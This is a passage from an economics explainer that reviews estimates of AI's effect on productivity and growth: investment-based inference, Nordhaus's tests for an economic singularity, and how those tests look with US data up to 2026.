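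The elasticity is uncertain too. Data on accelerators cover too few years, so Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated it from investment in computers of all kinds. Nearly all their estimates from 500 resampled datasets fell between 0.76 and 0.95, but their search procedure started from values below 1 and was unlikely to find higher ones. With an assumed elasticity of 1.2, halving the price raises output by only 0.6%. They attribute the smaller gain to AI replacing skilled workers and equipment instead of making them more productive. But changing the elasticity also changes the economy that the model starts from, which may account for part of the difference.

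### Inferring productivity from investment plans

Wachter and Wachter ask, without using prices, how much more productive AI must have become for the largest technology companies' investment plans to make sense. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Their investment for 2024 through 2027 totals $2,452 billion, based on actual spending for the first two years, forecasts for 2026 and the paper's own estimates for 2027.

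At a depreciation rate of 25%, investment of $155 billion a year maintains a capital stock of $620 billion. In the model, the best size for that stock is proportional to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, companies want $1,668 billion of capital. After a year's depreciation they have $465 billion left, so they must buy $1,203 billion more, then replace $417 billion in each of the next three years. The four-year total is almost exactly what companies plan to spend, so Wachter and Wachter infer that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.

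They estimate that this would raise GDP by 5.4% by 2030, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. With one or two further jumps of the same size, their estimates rise to 20% and 58%. The first jump comes from the investment figures, but the other two depend on an assumed 50% chance of another jump in each of two years.

The 5.4% figure depends heavily on capital's share of the AI sector's income. The companies are adding about $1 trillion of capital, and each dollar has to earn 40 cents a year to cover depreciation and a 15% return. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital receives a third of the sector's income, so each extra dollar of capital requires $1.20 of output a year. If capital received two-thirds, 60 cents would be enough, and the gain in GDP would be about half as large. A high capital share seems plausible for data centres because Korinek and McKelvey estimate that staff cost less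 than 0.2% of the computing's value.

This method can detect gains that hardware prices miss, such as better algorithms or new uses for AI. The constant-share formula cannot explain why companies would increase their investment sevenfold between 2022 and 2027, because it implies that spending on compute grows only as fast as the economy. But investment plans reflect managers' expectations, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk of a bubble to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers turned out to want. Even companies that judge the technology correctly may overbuild if each expects to win most of the same market.

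## Testing whether growth is about to accelerate

William Nordhaus used a growth model to identify trends that should appear before cheaper computing makes growth take off, then looked for them in US data. He found two of these trends, and at their recent pace both were about a century from the levels at which growth takes off in his model. Data up to 2026 strengthen the evidence for both trends, but productivity growth still shows no acceleration. His tests can detect a takeoff that builds over decades, but they could miss a sudden one.

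### Nordhaus's model

The model has one production function:

Y = F(AK, L)

Y is output and K is information capital, such as computers and software. L is labour, which also stands in for every other input. A is the productivity of capital, and it grows at a constant rate h. Unlike q in the 1997 model, A improves old machines as well as new ones. People invest a constant fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. If β is capital's share of income, output grows at

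g_Y = β(h + g_K) + (1 − β)g_L

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1, β never changes. Capital eventually grows as fast as output, so with constant labour the growth rate settles at βh/(1 − β). If β is 0.3 and h is 10%, output grows 4.3% a year indefinitely.

When σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero as effective capital (AK) outgrows labour, and output per worker eventually stops rising.

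When σ is above 1, capital's share approaches 100%. Labour no longer limits output, which becomes proportional to AK, and growth tends to

g_Y = h + s·Y/K − δ

Y/K now rises at the rate h, so the same saving rate expands the capital stock faster every year. Suppose h is 10%, the saving rate s is 20% and nothing wears out. When each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, capital grows 10% and output 20%. About seven years later each dollar produces a dollar, so capital grows 20% and output 30%. After another seven years the rates are 40% and 50%. The growth rate rises without limit, although output is finite at every date.

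In a simulation with A growing 10% a year, an elasticity of 1.25 and constant labour, Nordhaus found that growth rises sharply after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are growing 200% a year, even as workers' share of income falls towards zero. He defines an economic singularity as growth passing 20% a year, which happens in the simulation when capital's share reaches about 80%.

### The original results

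Growth could also speed up if consumers shifted their spending towards products that are quickly getting cheaper. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 and found a slight shift away from such products, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards them could raise growth only to the pace of the fastest-improving industry, so it wouldn't produce a singularity.

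The other six tests concern production. The table gives the results from his January 2017 revision.

| Sign of a coming takeoff | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below the 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
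| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital | Software, research and creative works rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from information technology | No general acceleration in other industries | Negative |

Including the consumption test, five of the seven results are negative or ambiguous.

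The elasticity is the most important number in the model and among the hardest to estimate. Capital's share may have risen because firms can easily replace workers with machines, which implies a high elasticity, or because new technology favoured capital for some other reason. Nordhaus estimated the elasticity at 1.08 when he assumed that technology had no such bias and 0.66 when he allowed for a steady one. His estimates for information capital were above 1 for 1929–2015, but only 0.6 for computers after 2000.

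The last test in the table is for improvements in computers that statisticians have missed. If computers were getting better faster than official figures show, productivity would appear to accelerate in the businesses that use them, such as airlines or steelmakers, because they would produce more from the same measured inputs. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration of this kind.

Consumers' own purchases of information technology need a separate check. Nordhaus put them at about 2.5% of GDP, so underestimating productivity growth there by 10 percentage points a year would hide 0.25 percentage points of overall growth, not the 0.025 he calculated. He considered an error that large an upper bound, so the true gap is probably smaller. A constant gap wouldn't hide an acceleration, though it could hide a meaningful amount of growth.

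### The price of capital

The 2015 version of the paper tested capital prices and wages rather than the elasticity and hidden gains. If A doubles, the quality-adjusted price of capital should halve relative to the price of output, but Nordhaus compared capital prices with wages. Private fixed assets of all kinds became cheaper relative to wages, though more slowly after 2000.

Wages are a poor yardstick for this prediction. If a better way of organising work raises wages 2% a year while machine prices rise with other prices, machines become 2% cheaper relative to wages without any progress in making them. Adding Nordhaus's own figures for real wage growth gives an estimate of the change relative to output:

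| Period | Capital relative to wages, per year | Real wages, per year | Capital relative to output, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −1.4% | +1.8% | +0.4% |
| 1990–2000 | −1.5% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
| 2000–2012 | −0.5% | +1.1% | +0.6% |

So capital as a whole seems to have become slightly more expensive relative to output. This calculation is approximate, partly because the last wage figure runs to 2013. With his wage series for private business, which grew faster, the increase is about 1% a year in all three periods.

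Buildings explain most of this, because structures, including houses, made up 78% of the value of private capital in 2012. Equipment made up 16% and intellectual property 6%. Weighting by rental cost would give buildings less influence, and when Gourio and Rognlie did that, they found a modest decline in capital prices relative to consumption.

A price test limited to computers would have been clearly positive, but it wouldn't have shown that growth was about to accelerate. In Nordhaus's model, A grows at the same rate whatever the elasticity, so capital gets cheaper just as quickly in an economy that will stagnate as in one that will take off.

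The final version, which Nordhaus published in 2021, has no newer figures for this test because it repeats the six tests from the 2017 revision. Its other capital data are probably old too, because the spreadsheet of capital stocks in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) was last modified in June 2014.

### Projecting capital's share

Nordhaus dated the takeoff by extending the trend in capital's share in a straight line. At 0.47 percentage points a year, a share of about 40% in 2015 reaches 80% around 2100. His model doesn't produce a straight line, though. With a constant elasticity, the ratio of capital's share to labour's follows

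growth of log(β/(1 − β)) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × growth of (AK/L)

Suppose σ is 1.25, so the multiplier is 0.2. A grows 7% a year and capital per worker initially grows 3%, so AK/L grows 10%. The log of the ratio then rises by 0.02 a year, which raises a 40% share by about 0.48 points in the first year, almost exactly the observed trend. If AK/L kept growing at 10%, the share would take about 90 years to reach 80%, slightly longer than the straight-line projection. But higher output raises investment, so AK/L grows faster over time. With capital wearing out at 5% a year, the share reaches 80% after about 63 years and growth passes 20% after about 67.

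In that example, output per worker initially grows 4% a year, about twice as fast as in the United States. If instead A grows 3%, capital per worker initially grows 2% and σ is 1.67, output starts out growing 2% a year and capital's share rises at the same initial pace as before. That share reaches 80% after about 72 years, when output is growing only 7% a year, and output growth doesn't pass 20% until about year 114.

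The same trend in capital's share is therefore compatible with takeoff dates nearly 50 years apart, and an 80% share doesn't always coincide with 20% growth. The projection also assumes that the trend comes from substitution, but Nordhaus noted that part of the rise might come from housing or measurement error.

### Takeoffs the tests could miss

Capital's share is even harder to interpret if technology changes which tasks machines can do. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, distinguish automation, in which machines take over new tasks, from improvements in machines that do already automated tasks. Automation raises capital's share, while better machines lower it because the tasks are complements and the automated ones become a smaller part of total cost.

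Automation and growth in effective capital can have offsetting effects on capital's share of income. Suppose all tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Doubling effective capital per worker then halves the ratio of capital's income to labour's. If the share of tasks done by machines also rises from 40% to about 49%, the ratio returns to its original level, even though output has grown. A steady capital share is therefore consistent with rapid technological change, and a rising share may mean only that automation is outpacing improvements in existing machines. If machines eventually did every task, labour would stop limiting output, even with an elasticity below 1.

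In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson read Nordhaus's results as a rejection of the singularity model. Four of its six predictions had the wrong sign, and Hanson added that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. He asked whether anybody could find a simple singularity model that fits the data better. His reading is fair for a model in which the same steady process has operated for decades, but rejecting that model doesn't rule out other routes to rapid growth.

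*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one such route. In its model, accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but each makes the other more valuable, and accumulating both makes output unbounded in finite time. Unlike Nordhaus's model, it doesn't require capital and labour to be close substitutes, so an elasticity of substitution between them below 1 would not rule out this kind of takeoff. The model shows only that such a takeoff is theoretically possible, which is not evidence that one is coming.

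If AI sped up its own improvement only after reaching some threshold of ability, data from before that point might show no sign of the acceleration. In the model, h or σ would jump, and projections from their old values couldn't predict the jump. This seriously limits what the tests can rule out. It also means that the data can't support a threshold theory until the threshold has been crossed.

Interest rates might give earlier warning because they depend on expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. For this reason, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators updated monthly, includes the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds. In July 2026 the rate was high but not clearly outside its historical range. Investors can be wrong about AI, and rates also rise for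 other reasons, such as government borrowing.

Nordhaus's equations imply that interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, because each unit of capital produces more output every year once σ is above 1 and capital's share is close to 100%. He wrote instead that rates would fall to zero.

### The tests with data to 2026

None of the negative results has clearly turned positive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports how much output US businesses get from a given amount of capital and labour. This measure grew 1.0% a year in 2019–2025, faster than the 0.6% of 2007–2019 but slower than the 1.3% of 2000–2007. Its growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025.

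*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that growth in output per hour rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. But CSIS finds that the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic than a gain from technology. Firms take years to learn to use new equipment, so weak productivity growth doesn't show that AI will have little effect.

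Capital's share has kept rising, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the rise as strong evidence of a transformation. The lab compares recent values with a trend held flat at its 2010 level, so an indicator can get that rating by continuing an old trend. The lab itself describes the share as continuing its historical rise and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The results for information capital have changed more. In Nordhaus's data, information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012, which was evidence against a computer-led takeoff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that this equipment's share of business equipment has since recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. Software and research have also continued to grow as a share of business assets.

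The recovery could mean that the elasticity for computers has risen above the 0.6 that Nordhaus found after 2000. It could also come from companies building data centres ahead of demand. Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimate of 0.89 for AI capital is still below 1. The amount of equipment was also not growing especially fast before 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that information-processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to the growth of businesses' capital in 2024, less than in either of the previous two years.

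The measured trend in the ratio of capital to output depends on how statisticians weight capital. Nordhaus's measure fell 1.2% a year in the 1990s. The Bureau weights capital by rental cost, and its figures imply that the ratio rose 0.7% a year in 1990–2007 and 0.3% a year in 2007–2019, then fell 0.1% a year in 2019–2025. Neither measure shows the accelerating rise Nordhaus was looking for.

But his model doesn't necessarily imply an accelerating rise. In the example with σ at 1.25, effective capital grows 6% a year faster than output at the start and less than 5% faster after 60 years, just before the takeoff. Eventually the two grow at the same rate. The Stanford lab left this test out because a takeoff could eventually make the ratio fall, as each unit of capital produces more.

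Newer price data don't reverse the capital-price result. Official data show that from 1970 to 2020, equipment prices fell about 2.4% a year relative to the general price level, while prices of structures rose about 1.2% a year. If these changes are weighted by 2012 shares of the capital stock and intellectual property prices are held flat, they imply that the relative price of capital as a whole rose about 0.5% a year. AI hardware prices have fallen much faster, but computers were only 0.5% of the capital stock in 2012. If their prices fell 22% a year, computers would need to be about 2.5% of the stock to offset that increase.
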